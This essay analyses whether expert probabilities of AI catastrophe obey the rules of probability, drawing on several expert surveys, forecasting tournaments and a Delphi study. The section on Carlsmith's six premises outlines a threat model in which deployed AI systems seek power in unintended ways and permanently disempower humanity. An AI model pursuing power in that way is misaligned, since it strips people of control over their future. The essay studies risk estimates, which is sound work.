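# Reconciling Inconsistent Expert Probabilities of AI Catastrophe

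## Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe and the rules they must obey

Since at least 2016, researchers have asked experts how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Respondents include machine-learning researchers, specialists in nuclear and biological risk, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Their answers often conflict, sometimes because people hold different views and sometimes because the numbers break the arithmetical rules that probabilities must obey, so they cannot all be right. Anyone using these estimates has to find the conflict and its cause, then decide whether to repair the estimates, combine them or report them as they stand.

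Suppose someone assigns a 5% probability to AI causing human extinction, and 10% to humans losing control of advanced AI and going extinct as a result. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable. At least one of the numbers must change, but the rules of probability don't determine which. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports medians of 5% and 10% for two similarly worded questions, though both also counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and no respondent answered both.

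### Five rules

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines a list of probabilities as coherent if a single probability distribution yields every number on it, and incoherent otherwise. Incoherence is a property of the whole list, since numbers such as 5% and 10% are each valid probabilities on their own. Most of the incoherence that matters for AI risk breaks at least one of five rules.

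| Rule | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | 5% on AI causing extinction by 2100 requires 95% on AI not causing it by then. |
| Subset | If A cannot happen without B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be likelier than extinction from AI by any route. |
| Partition | If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities add to 100% | 60% on AI turning out well, 20% on neutral and 30% on badly is ten points too many. |
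| Product of conditionals | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 60% on human-level AI by 2070, and 10% on extinction by 2100 if it arrives, makes 6% for both. |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | With 0.5% on extinction if human-level AI does not arrive by 2070, the total is 6% + 0.2% = 6.2%. |

The product rule extends to longer chains, provided each new factor is conditional on all the earlier steps. An expert who gives only stand-alone probabilities for the steps has not supplied the conditional probabilities needed to apply the rule.

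The subset rule is the only inequality in the table. An expert who gives 5% to extinction from AI may give anything from 0% to 5% to extinction through loss of control. Under the other rules, the numbers already given determine the remaining one. Hess and Levine also point to a limit that people easily overlook because it applies even when nobody has asked about the combined event. The sum of two events' probabilities, minus the probability that both happen, cannot exceed 100%. So an expert who gives 70% to AI raising living standards and 60% to AI causing mass unemployment must give at least 30% to both happening.

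### Odds and scores

Percentages are an awkward scale for rare events. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, −2.20 at 10%, −2.94 at 5%, −4.60 at 1% and −6.91 at 0.1%. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−x).

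Converting probabilities to log-odds changes which differences look large. The steps from 0.1% to 1% and from 50% to 50.9% are both 0.9 percentage points, but in log-odds the first is 2.31 and the second is 0.04. When two experts differ tenfold about a small risk, their disagreement is therefore clear in log-odds but barely visible in percentage points.

Scoring rules measure how good a forecast was once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Some writers, including Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, double the score, which does not change how forecasters rank.

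The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose an expert believes the probability of catastrophe is 10% but could report any number q. The expected Brier penalty is 0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × q², which simplifies to 0.09 + (q − 0.1)² and is smallest when q is 10%. If the penalty used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, its expected value would be 0.1 + 0.8q, which is smallest at q = 0. Any expert who believes the probability is below 50% would then get the best expected score by reporting zero.

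Karger and his co-authors prefer another proper rule for existential risk, the logarithmic score, because it is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it runs from minus infinity to 0, and higher is better. Suppose one forecaster gave an event 1%, another gave it 0.1%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave the event 0% scores minus infinity, and no later forecast can raise their average.

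Some scholars object that both rules treat overestimates and underestimates alike, when underestimating an extinction risk is surely the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues would keep the scoring rule neutral and let policymakers account for the asymmetry when they set priorities. That seems right, and it is nearly essential for reconciling several estimates. If one expert raises a probability as a precaution and another does not, their estimates are not comparable, and no arithmetic can detect the adjustment.

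### Why anyone should want coherence

The older argument treats a person's stated probability as a betting price. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability will buy or sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. The person in the opening case will therefore buy a ticket on extinction through loss of control for $10 and sell a ticket on extinction from AI by any route for $5.

| What happens | Ticket bought for $10 | Ticket sold for $5 | Net result |
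|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction from AI | −$10 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Extinction through loss of control | +$90 | −$95 | −$5 |
| Extinction from AI by another route | −$10 | −$95 | −$105 |

The person loses at least $5 in every row. Bettors call such a set of wagers a Dutch book, and Hess and Levine say one reason for a market maker to quote coherent prices is to avoid one.

The probabilities are inconsistent even if nobody bets, because the person values the narrower ticket above one that pays in all the same cases and in others too. The argument therefore doesn't depend on actual gambling. As an account of gambling it is weak, since people can decline to bet or quote a higher price for selling than for buying, and for extinction it is absurd, since nobody would be left to collect. A grant-maker with the same two probabilities would see eliminating one cause of AI extinction as twice as valuable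 as eliminating all of them.

The second argument is about accuracy rather than money. Predd and colleagues proved, in a theorem restated by Hess and Levine, that under any proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that scores better however events turn out. An incoherent forecaster can therefore know, before learning anything about the future, that a more accurate set of probabilities exists.

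The guarantee is only that some coherent set of probabilities will score better than the incoherent one; other coherent sets can score worse. Someone who moved from 5% and 10% to 90% for both events would become coherent but would score far worse than before if no catastrophe came. Giving 0% to both would also be coherent. The rules constrain how a person's probabilities fit together but barely limit how high they should be.

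### One person's incoherence, two people's disagreement

Suppose Ann gives AI-caused extinction a 2% chance of happening and a 98% chance of not happening, while Ben gives it 20% and 80%. They disagree, but neither has broken a rule, because each person's two probabilities add up to 100%. A set of probabilities is incoherent only if the numbers within it break the rules, so two people can disagree while both are coherent.

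Writers use the phrase "inconsistent expert judgments" both for incoherence within one expert's estimates and for disagreement between experts, partly because the same mathematics can handle both. Hess and Levine allow the same event to appear on a list more than once and allow the estimates to come from one expert or from several. If Ann's 2% and Ben's 20% for the same event go on one list, the list is incoherent by their definition, because no distribution gives one event two probabilities. This setup is convenient for merging forecasts, but calling Ann and Ben themselves incoherent would be misleading.

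The betting argument for making one person's probabilities coherent does not automatically extend to a panel. A trader could buy the $100 ticket from Ann for $2, sell it to Ben for $20 and keep $18 whatever happens. Ann and Ben are certain to lose $18 between them, but neither faces a sure loss alone, since Ann gains if there is no extinction and Ben gains (on paper) if there is. Their joint loss matters if they pool their money or have to act as one body, as a government advised by both of them would. A panel may have good reason to settle on one number, but a merged figure discards what Ann's and Ben's different answers reveal about what each of them knows, assumes or takes the question to mean.

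Strictly speaking, the opening case belongs to neither type, because the 5% and the 10% are medians from separate groups of respondents. The medians are inconsistent, but possibly no individual respondent holds inconsistent beliefs.

### Three panels

What we can learn from a panel about either kind of conflict depends on who answered which questions. The largest of the three panels is the survey behind the opening case, which in October 2023 questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year in one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of machines that outperform humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Each also received one of three questions, on extinction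 or disempowerment from AI advances in general, from AI advances within the next 100 years, or from human inability to control AI.

Random assignment makes this design good for measuring how wording shifts a group's answers but poor for detecting contradictions in an individual's answers, because nobody saw more than one of the three extinction questions. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and only about 10% reported having thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

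The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the others experts in fields related to existential risk. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write rationales that improved other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe four months of discussion between the two groups. Participants also predicted one another's forecasts. The tournament paired questions about catastrophe by 2100 with dozens of shorter-run ones so that the organisers could compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The same people answered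 many related questions, so an analyst can check far more within one person's answers than in the 2023 survey.

The same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey, since the summer of 2025. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in AI companies or on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same surveys, and panelists explain their reasoning in writing. The early waves dealt more with AI's capabilities, adoption and social effects than with extinction. The panel also repeats questions over time. Its eighth wave, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), repeated a first-wave question about AI's impact on society by 2040. A person who answers 10% one year and 20% the next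 is not being incoherent, because they may have learned something in between.

### The missing feedback

Karger and colleagues warned in 2022 that the existential-risk questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, by which time it could be too late to act on the answers. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes so far, and the next group resolves in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute also examined whether accuracy on short-run questions could help identify whose forecasts to trust about the end of the century. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

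Waiting until 2100 would not do much to show which expert's probability was better either. Suppose one expert gives catastrophe by then a probability of 1% and another gives it 5%. If no catastrophe occurs, the evidence favours the first expert by only 99 to 95, or about 1.04 to 1, because the two experts gave that outcome 99% and 95%. If a catastrophe does occur, the evidence favours the second expert by 5 to 1, but it comes too late for anyone to use.

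Karger and colleagues propose a faster substitute in which teams of proven forecasters predict each other's median answers and learn within days how close they came. They concede that two teams may converge because they share a misconception. Comparing an expert's numbers with one another requires no outcome or second team, so it can begin on the day the answers arrive.

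## Checking a set of estimates for contradictions

Some contradictions appear only when several estimates are considered together. Suppose an expert gives a 10% probability to a catastrophe through misuse of AI, 15% to one through loss of control of AI, and 30% to an AI catastrophe of any kind. The first two estimates are both below 30%, so they satisfy the subset rule. But if the expert thinks that every AI catastrophe would involve misuse, loss of control or both, the third estimate can be at most 25%, the sum of the first two.

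### The feasibility test

A general test catches this kind of error and every simpler one. The analyst first lists the events with their definitions and deadlines, then writes down the logical relations between them. Here an AI catastrophe occurs exactly when misuse, loss of control, or both occur. Deadlines create relations too, since any catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe by 2100.

The next step is to list the possible worlds, meaning the combinations of events that the relations allow. Three events give eight combinations of yes and no, and the relations rule out four of them (misuse without an AI catastrophe, for example). Each of the four remaining worlds has an unknown probability. These probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 100%, and the probabilities of the worlds in which an event happens must add up to the expert's estimate for that event. The estimates are coherent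 if some set of probabilities meets all these conditions.

| World | Misuse | Loss of control | AI catastrophe | Probability required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | No | No | No | 70% |
| Misuse alone | Yes | No | Yes | 15% |
| Loss of control alone | No | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | −5% |

Only one set of numbers satisfies the equations, and it includes −5%, so no probability distribution fits the estimates. If the expert had given 20% to an AI catastrophe of any kind, the probabilities of the four worlds would have been 80%, 5%, 10% and 5%, and the estimates would have been consistent.

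The equations for four worlds can be solved by hand. With more events, there are usually many more worlds than estimates, so the equations have infinitely many solutions and the difficulty is finding one without negative probabilities. The standard method is linear programming, which is normally used to find the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. Here the analyst only needs to know whether a solution exists.

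When the estimates are contradictory, the solver can also return a proof, which is a weighted combination of the estimates whose value would be impossible if they were coherent. In the example, take the number of routes that occur and subtract 1 if there is an AI catastrophe. The result is 0 in three worlds and 1 in the fourth, so its average cannot be negative, yet the expert's numbers give 10% + 15% − 30% = −5%. The same combination is a Dutch book. The expert would sell tickets that pay $100 on misuse and on loss of control for $10 and $15, buy one on AI catastrophe for $30, and lose at least $5 in every world. The proof is useful for a long list because it identifies a group of estimates that contradict each other.

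Hess and Levine explain why it is hard to check estimates by writing out every rule they must obey. The coherent lists of probabilities for a given set of events form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. The corners, which correspond to the possible worlds, are easy to describe, but the faces, which correspond to the rules, take much more work. Linear programming avoids that work because it requires only a list of the possible worlds.

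Two adjustments make the test usable on real answers. First, the analyst writes a conditional estimate, such as 10% for catastrophe if human-level AI arrives, as a requirement that the worlds with both events have a tenth of the total probability of the worlds with human-level AI. Second, because people round, the analyst should let each answer vary a little. Someone who gives 33% to each of three outcomes, for a total of 99%, has not meaningfully contradicted themselves, and a range of 32.5% to 33.5% for each answer allows the total to reach 100%.

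A long list of estimates can be hard to check by listing every possible world. Twenty-four events allow up to 16.8 million worlds, which a computer can handle, but nobody could list the worlds for all 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. An analyst would have to test clusters of related questions instead. If any cluster is incoherent, so is the whole list, but the list can still be incoherent when every cluster passes.

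### What overlapping risks allow

Experts often estimate several risks separately without saying how likely it is that at least one of them happens. The separate numbers only give limits:

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ the sum of the probabilities, or 100% if the sum is larger

The lower limit applies when the other risks occur only in worlds where the largest one does too. The upper limit applies when the risks overlap as little as possible. For misuse at 10% and loss of control at 15%, the chance of at least one is between 15% and 25%. If the two were independent, it would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5%, but independence is an extra assumption that the expert may not share. A shared cause, such as a race between developers, would tend to make the risks occur together and bring the figure closer to 15%.

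### Where the contradiction arises

A failed test shows that a list of estimates is incoherent, but the list may not represent any one person's views. If one person gave all the estimates in one sitting, that person's answers conflict. If different groups answered different questions, each respondent may be coherent, and the conflict may come from the wording or from who happened to be in each group. Summarising the answers can also create a conflict, even if the same people answered every question coherently.

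Suppose Cara, Dev and Eli each divide 100% among an AI catastrophe, some other catastrophe and no catastrophe.

| | AI catastrophe | Other catastrophe | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 1% | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| Dev | 1% | 20% | 79% | 100% |
| Eli | 30% | 1% | 69% | 100% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 79% | 81% |
| Mean | 10.7% | 7.3% | 82% | 100% |

All three experts' estimates are coherent, but their medians add up to only 81%. A median doesn't depend on how far the highest answer is from the others, so the medians don't reflect Eli's 30% on AI or Dev's 20% on other causes. A reader who added the medians for the two kinds of catastrophe would put the total risk at 2%, although two of the three experts put it above 20%.

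This happened in AI Impacts' 2023 researcher survey, where each respondent divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the medians, in that order, as 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to 75%. The means are 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, which add up to 100%.

If each expert's probabilities add up correctly, the mean probabilities will too, as long as the same people answer every question. But multiplying mean probabilities generally gives a different result from averaging each expert's product. For example, if one expert gives human-level AI a 50% chance and catastrophe a 20% chance if it arrives, and another gives 90% and 2%, their joint probabilities are 10% and 1.8%, with a mean of 5.9%. Multiplying their mean answers, 70% and 11%, gives 7.7%.

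Some conflicts between medians, however, do not come from taking the median. If each member of a group gives the narrower event a probability no higher than the broader one's, the group's median for the narrower event will be no higher either. Medians from one group also satisfy the complement rule if each member's answers do. So when a pair of medians breaks the subset rule, the analyst should look for the cause in the individual answers or in a difference between the groups.

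### The 2023 researcher survey

The survey's medians of 5% and 10% for extinction or disempowerment are such a pair. The full results include the means, which are much higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
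| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines come to outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean, as it should. Specifying loss of control raised both the mean and the median, even though it narrows the event. Each respondent saw only one of the three extinction questions, so the conflict is between groups of respondents.

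The gap is more plausibly due to the wording of the questions than to chance differences between the groups who answered them. Grace and colleagues report standard deviations of 23 and 26 points, which give the 3.2-point difference between the means a standard error of about 1.2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey also had medians of 5% and 10%, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%. Because the questions were randomly assigned, some respondents would probably have given the narrower event the higher number if they had answered the two questions on separate occasions. Nobody can tell which respondents would have done so, and they might well have corrected themselves if they had seen the questions side by side.

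The question about extremely bad outcomes allows a second comparison, this time between each respondent's own answers, because everyone received it along with an extinction question. The medians look consistent, at 5% for both extremely bad outcomes and extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, but the means are 9% and 16.2%, respectively.

These two means are not contradictory, because the 9% is conditional on machines eventually outperforming humans at every task and the 16.2% is not. By the rule of total probability, a person's overall number must lie between their number for worlds where such machines exist and their number for worlds where they never do. Suppose someone held both means as personal estimates, counted extinction and disempowerment as extremely bad, and thought such machines 80% likely. They would have to give extinction or disempowerment at least a 45% chance in worlds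 where such machines never exist. This view is coherent but very strange, because it makes weaker AI several times more dangerous than stronger AI.

An analyst could count the people in this position using the anonymised answers that Grace and colleagues have released. A total of 2,637 respondents answered one of the extinction questions. If a respondent gives probability b to extremely bad outcomes and a higher probability x to extinction, the total-probability rule implies that they must also give at least a (x − b)/(1 − b) chance that such machines will never exist. If b is 5% and x is 40%, that chance is at least 37%.

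Some respondents also gave the year by which they thought such machines had a 90% chance of being feasible, assuming that science continued without major disruption. If that assumption holds and feasible machines get built, the chance that they are never built is at most 10%. A respondent in this group who gives 5% to extremely bad outcomes can then coherently give extinction at most 14.5%. One who gives extinction a higher probability has either contradicted themselves or rejected one of the assumptions, perhaps by not counting disempowerment as extremely bad.

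AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods treats the similar medians as evidence that the finding is robust, and concludes that the median researcher puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or something like it. That seems fair as a claim about the order of magnitude, but the similar medians are weaker support for any exact number because the means are so far apart.

### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

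The ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt directly with catastrophe. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains, a catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists estimated the chance of AI causing one under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

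| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The numbers rise with each later deadline, as they must. The 2% and the 10% don't conflict, since each assumes a different scenario.

Under rapid progress, the median expert also gave 15% to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Someone who gives 10% to an AI catastrophe and 15% to any catastrophe could consistently give anything from 5% to 15% to a catastrophe from another cause, because both could happen by 2100. Subtracting the two numbers gives only the lower end of that range.

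The institute avoided a similar mistake when it calculated AI's share of the total risk. It divided each respondent's number for AI by the same respondent's number for all causes, then took the median of those shares. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Under rapid progress, dividing the median for AI (10%) by the median for all causes (15%) happens to give the same answer, but the two methods give different answers for Cara, Dev and Eli. Their shares are 50%, 5% and 97%, so the median share is 50%, while dividing the median for AI by the median for any catastrophe gives 1/21, or about 5%. Calculating each person's share also reveals incoherent estimates, because anyone whose share is above 100% has broken the subset rule.

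The institute's report on the wave gives no overall probability of AI catastrophe across all scenarios, though it does give an unconditional forecast for the number of authoritarian states among the largest economies. It also gives no figure for moderate progress, the panel's middle scenario. Without these numbers, readers cannot run the total-probability check.

Roughly estimating what an unconditional answer would have to be requires a probability for each scenario. The nearest available figures come from the panel's first wave. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader objected that this misdescribed the question. The corrected wording, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, is that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that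 the world most resembles the rapid scenario, and 28% to choose the slow one.

The two versions mean different things. An expert who is sure that a 23% minority will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will. If we use the shares as probabilities anyway, moderate progress gets the remaining 49%. If the risk by 2100 under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%. An unconditional answer of 1% would then be worth following up, but it would not prove a contradiction, because the shares are not real probabilities and the other inputs are medians.

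### Comparing different studies

The Delphi method collects anonymous judgments over several rounds and shows participants one another's answers in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used it with 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The average ratings gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

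The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the eighteen risks overlap. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they overlapped completely, it would be only 10%. The upper limit is 100%, since the eighteen add up to 180%. In the actual estimates, the largest single risk is 21.5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than that. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that this chance is high, because they did not ask about it and the outcomes are probably correlated.

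The definitions make heavy overlap likely. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The chance that at least one of those two risks occurs is between 21.5% and 42.5%, and the study gives no way to narrow that range. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also describes power centralisation as increasing inequality, but lists increased inequality as a separate risk.

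Even the limits need careful interpretation, because the 24 averages do not all come from the same people. Participants rated only the risks in their own fields, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The 21.5% lower limit would apply to a person who held all 24 averages, but the panel did not forecast it.

On the scale published by MIT FutureTech, a risk counts as "catastrophic" if it causes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or harms such as a global loss of privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", which leaves out the financial losses and intangible harms. The scale counts financial losses as "severe" up to $10 billion and "catastrophic" from $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.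 The five levels therefore don't cover every possible financial loss, even though everyone's points add up to 100.

These details matter when comparing the study with the June 2026 panel, which also asked about a smaller harm. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031 was 25%. Multiplying the two medians gives a 15.5% chance of such an event by 2031, but this is only an approximation for the reasons already given.

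| Event | Deadline | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid) | Panel, median |
| Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | September 2030 | 21.5% | Delphi study, mean |
| AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 15.5% | Calculated from panel medians |
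| The same event | End of 2050 | 62% | Panel, median |

If the Delphi risks were independent, the chance of a larger harm by 2030 would be 85%. This would violate the subset rule, because the panel gives only 62% for a smaller harm by 2050. Most of the conflict comes from assuming independence. If the risks overlapped completely, the Delphi figure could be as low as 21.5%, which would satisfy the rule.

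The comparison at the earlier date is tighter. Here 21.5% is above 15.5% even with complete overlap, and more than a million deaths would count as at least 50. However, the Delphi figure includes intangible harms, which the panel's question does not, and its losses could build up over many incidents, whereas the panel's question was about an event. The Delphi figure is also a mean, and in the researcher survey the mean for AI extinction was three times the median.

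The Delphi figure is conditional too. If organisations and governments take cost-effective measures against AI risks, the average rating for dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5% to 12%. An expert who was unsure whether they would take these measures could coherently give 15.5%. So the two studies may not conflict, and if they do, the disagreement is between two groups of experts. To show that an individual expert's estimates are inconsistent, a researcher would have to ask the same people both questions, using matching definitions.

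## Comparing a direct estimate with one built from steps

One way to test an expert's consistency is to ask about the same event in two ways. The expert first gives a direct estimate, a single probability for the final event. Then they give a probability for each step leading to it, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the decomposed estimate, which by the product rule should equal the direct one. If an expert gives 10% to a catastrophe that requires three steps, and then gives the steps 50%, 40% and 20%, the decomposed estimate is 4%, so at least one of the four numbers has to change.

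The two questions must describe the same event, with the same deadline and the same route to it. The expert must also make the direct estimate without multiplying the probabilities of the steps, because otherwise the two numbers will agree automatically.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the chain of steps that much of the later debate uses. The chain ends in an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. It concerns AI systems that can beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from having power over people.

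| Premise, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power with a very large impact, such as $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
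| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new numbers for the steps. If only one premise changed, it must have been one of the two at 40%, which would have had to rise to about 78%, because raising any other premise to 100% would not double the total. The fifth premise is a plausible candidate. In replies published alongside Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Carlsmith had already considered raising it because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to end in full disempowerment than the original number implied.

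Anyone who quotes the 2021 steps beside the 2022 total is putting together numbers that Carlsmith never held at the same time.

### The superforecasters' answers

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same six premises. In September 2022, 21 of them answered alone. They then discussed the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined in, and a final round followed in May 2023. The group figures are all medians, including the overall probability, which is the median of the totals that individuals gave.

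| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the steps** | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
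| **Overall probability given** | About 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

No single person could coherently hold the May 2023 estimates. The last four premises multiply to 0.29%, so even someone certain of the first two could not coherently give an overall probability above that, yet the overall estimate was 1%. But these figures are medians, which need not match any one person's beliefs. The mismatch also changed direction between the two rounds, with the product of the premises going from about three times the overall estimate in 2022 to about a fifth of it in 2023.

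The median total can differ from the product of the median steps even when every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three forecasters each estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first gives 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%, but the product of the median steps is 1%. If the third forecaster had given 90% and 90%, the median total would still be 9%, but the product of the median steps would be 81%.

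We need the individual answers to find real contradictions, and a public spreadsheet has them for the first round. Thirteen of the 21 forecasters gave a total that matches the product of their probabilities for the individual steps, allowing for rounding. They probably calculated the total, in which case the match is no evidence of what they would have said if asked directly. Another four left an answer blank, gave a range or conflicting totals, or answered twice under different definitions.

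Of the remaining four, two gave totals fairly close to the product of their steps (5% against 2.8%, and 12% against 16%). The other two were far off, with totals of 5% against 0.007% and 15% against 0.4%. Both of them gave the same figure for the total as for disempowerment. Perhaps they gave the overall probability of disempowerment when the question was about its probability if the first four premises are true. If so, they misread the question rather than held a strange view of AI, but only the forecasters could confirm this.

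The superforecasters also answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In May 2023 their medians were 40% for AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, 6% for loss of control of AGI causing extinction or drastically curtailing humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. That is more than the 1% from the six-premise survey, but it covers an extra 130 years, so the two are compatible. If every catastrophe in the six-premise chain also counts as loss of control of AGI, the remaining 1.4 percentage points fall after 2070. Using the 0.2% product instead of the 1% would put more than nine-tenths of the risk after 2070, which is more surprising but still coherent.

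A forecaster can likewise give 80% to Carlsmith's systems by 2070 and only 40% to AGI by then, because those systems need to beat humans only at some tasks that confer power. That difference in definition may not justify a gap of 40 percentage points.

### Averaging the steps or averaging the totals

Multiplying the mean answers for each step can either overstate the mean of the experts' totals, as in the earlier example of 7.7% against 5.9%, or understate it. Suppose one expert gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Their totals are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. The mean answer for each step is 50%, so multiplying the means gives 25%.

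The 16-point gap is the covariance of the two sets of answers, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

If the first expert had instead said 90% and then 10%, and the second 10% and then 90%, each expert's total would be 9%. Multiplying the averaged steps would still give 25%, which is now too high. In practice, people who worry more about one step of an AI catastrophe often worry more about the others too. When they do, multiplying the averages understates the average total.

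The simplest remedy is to multiply each expert's steps together before averaging across experts. An analyst who also wants to publish group steps that multiply to that same average can weight each expert's second answer by their first. In the original example, the second step becomes (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 82%, and the product is 50% × 82%, or 41%.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a contest essay by Bates, reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. They estimated the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming that AGI is invented, both directly and in steps. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, and the average estimate built from steps was 18.7%. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the averages were 39.1% and 29.6%.

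Bates takes the fact that the two overall figures are close as a sign that people's answers were "quite internally valid". But 18.7% is the product of the six group averages, so the comparison is between averages. These could agree even if some respondents' direct estimates were far above the product of their own steps and others' were far below. A count of how many respondents' own two figures were close would be much better evidence.

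### Catastrophes outside the chain

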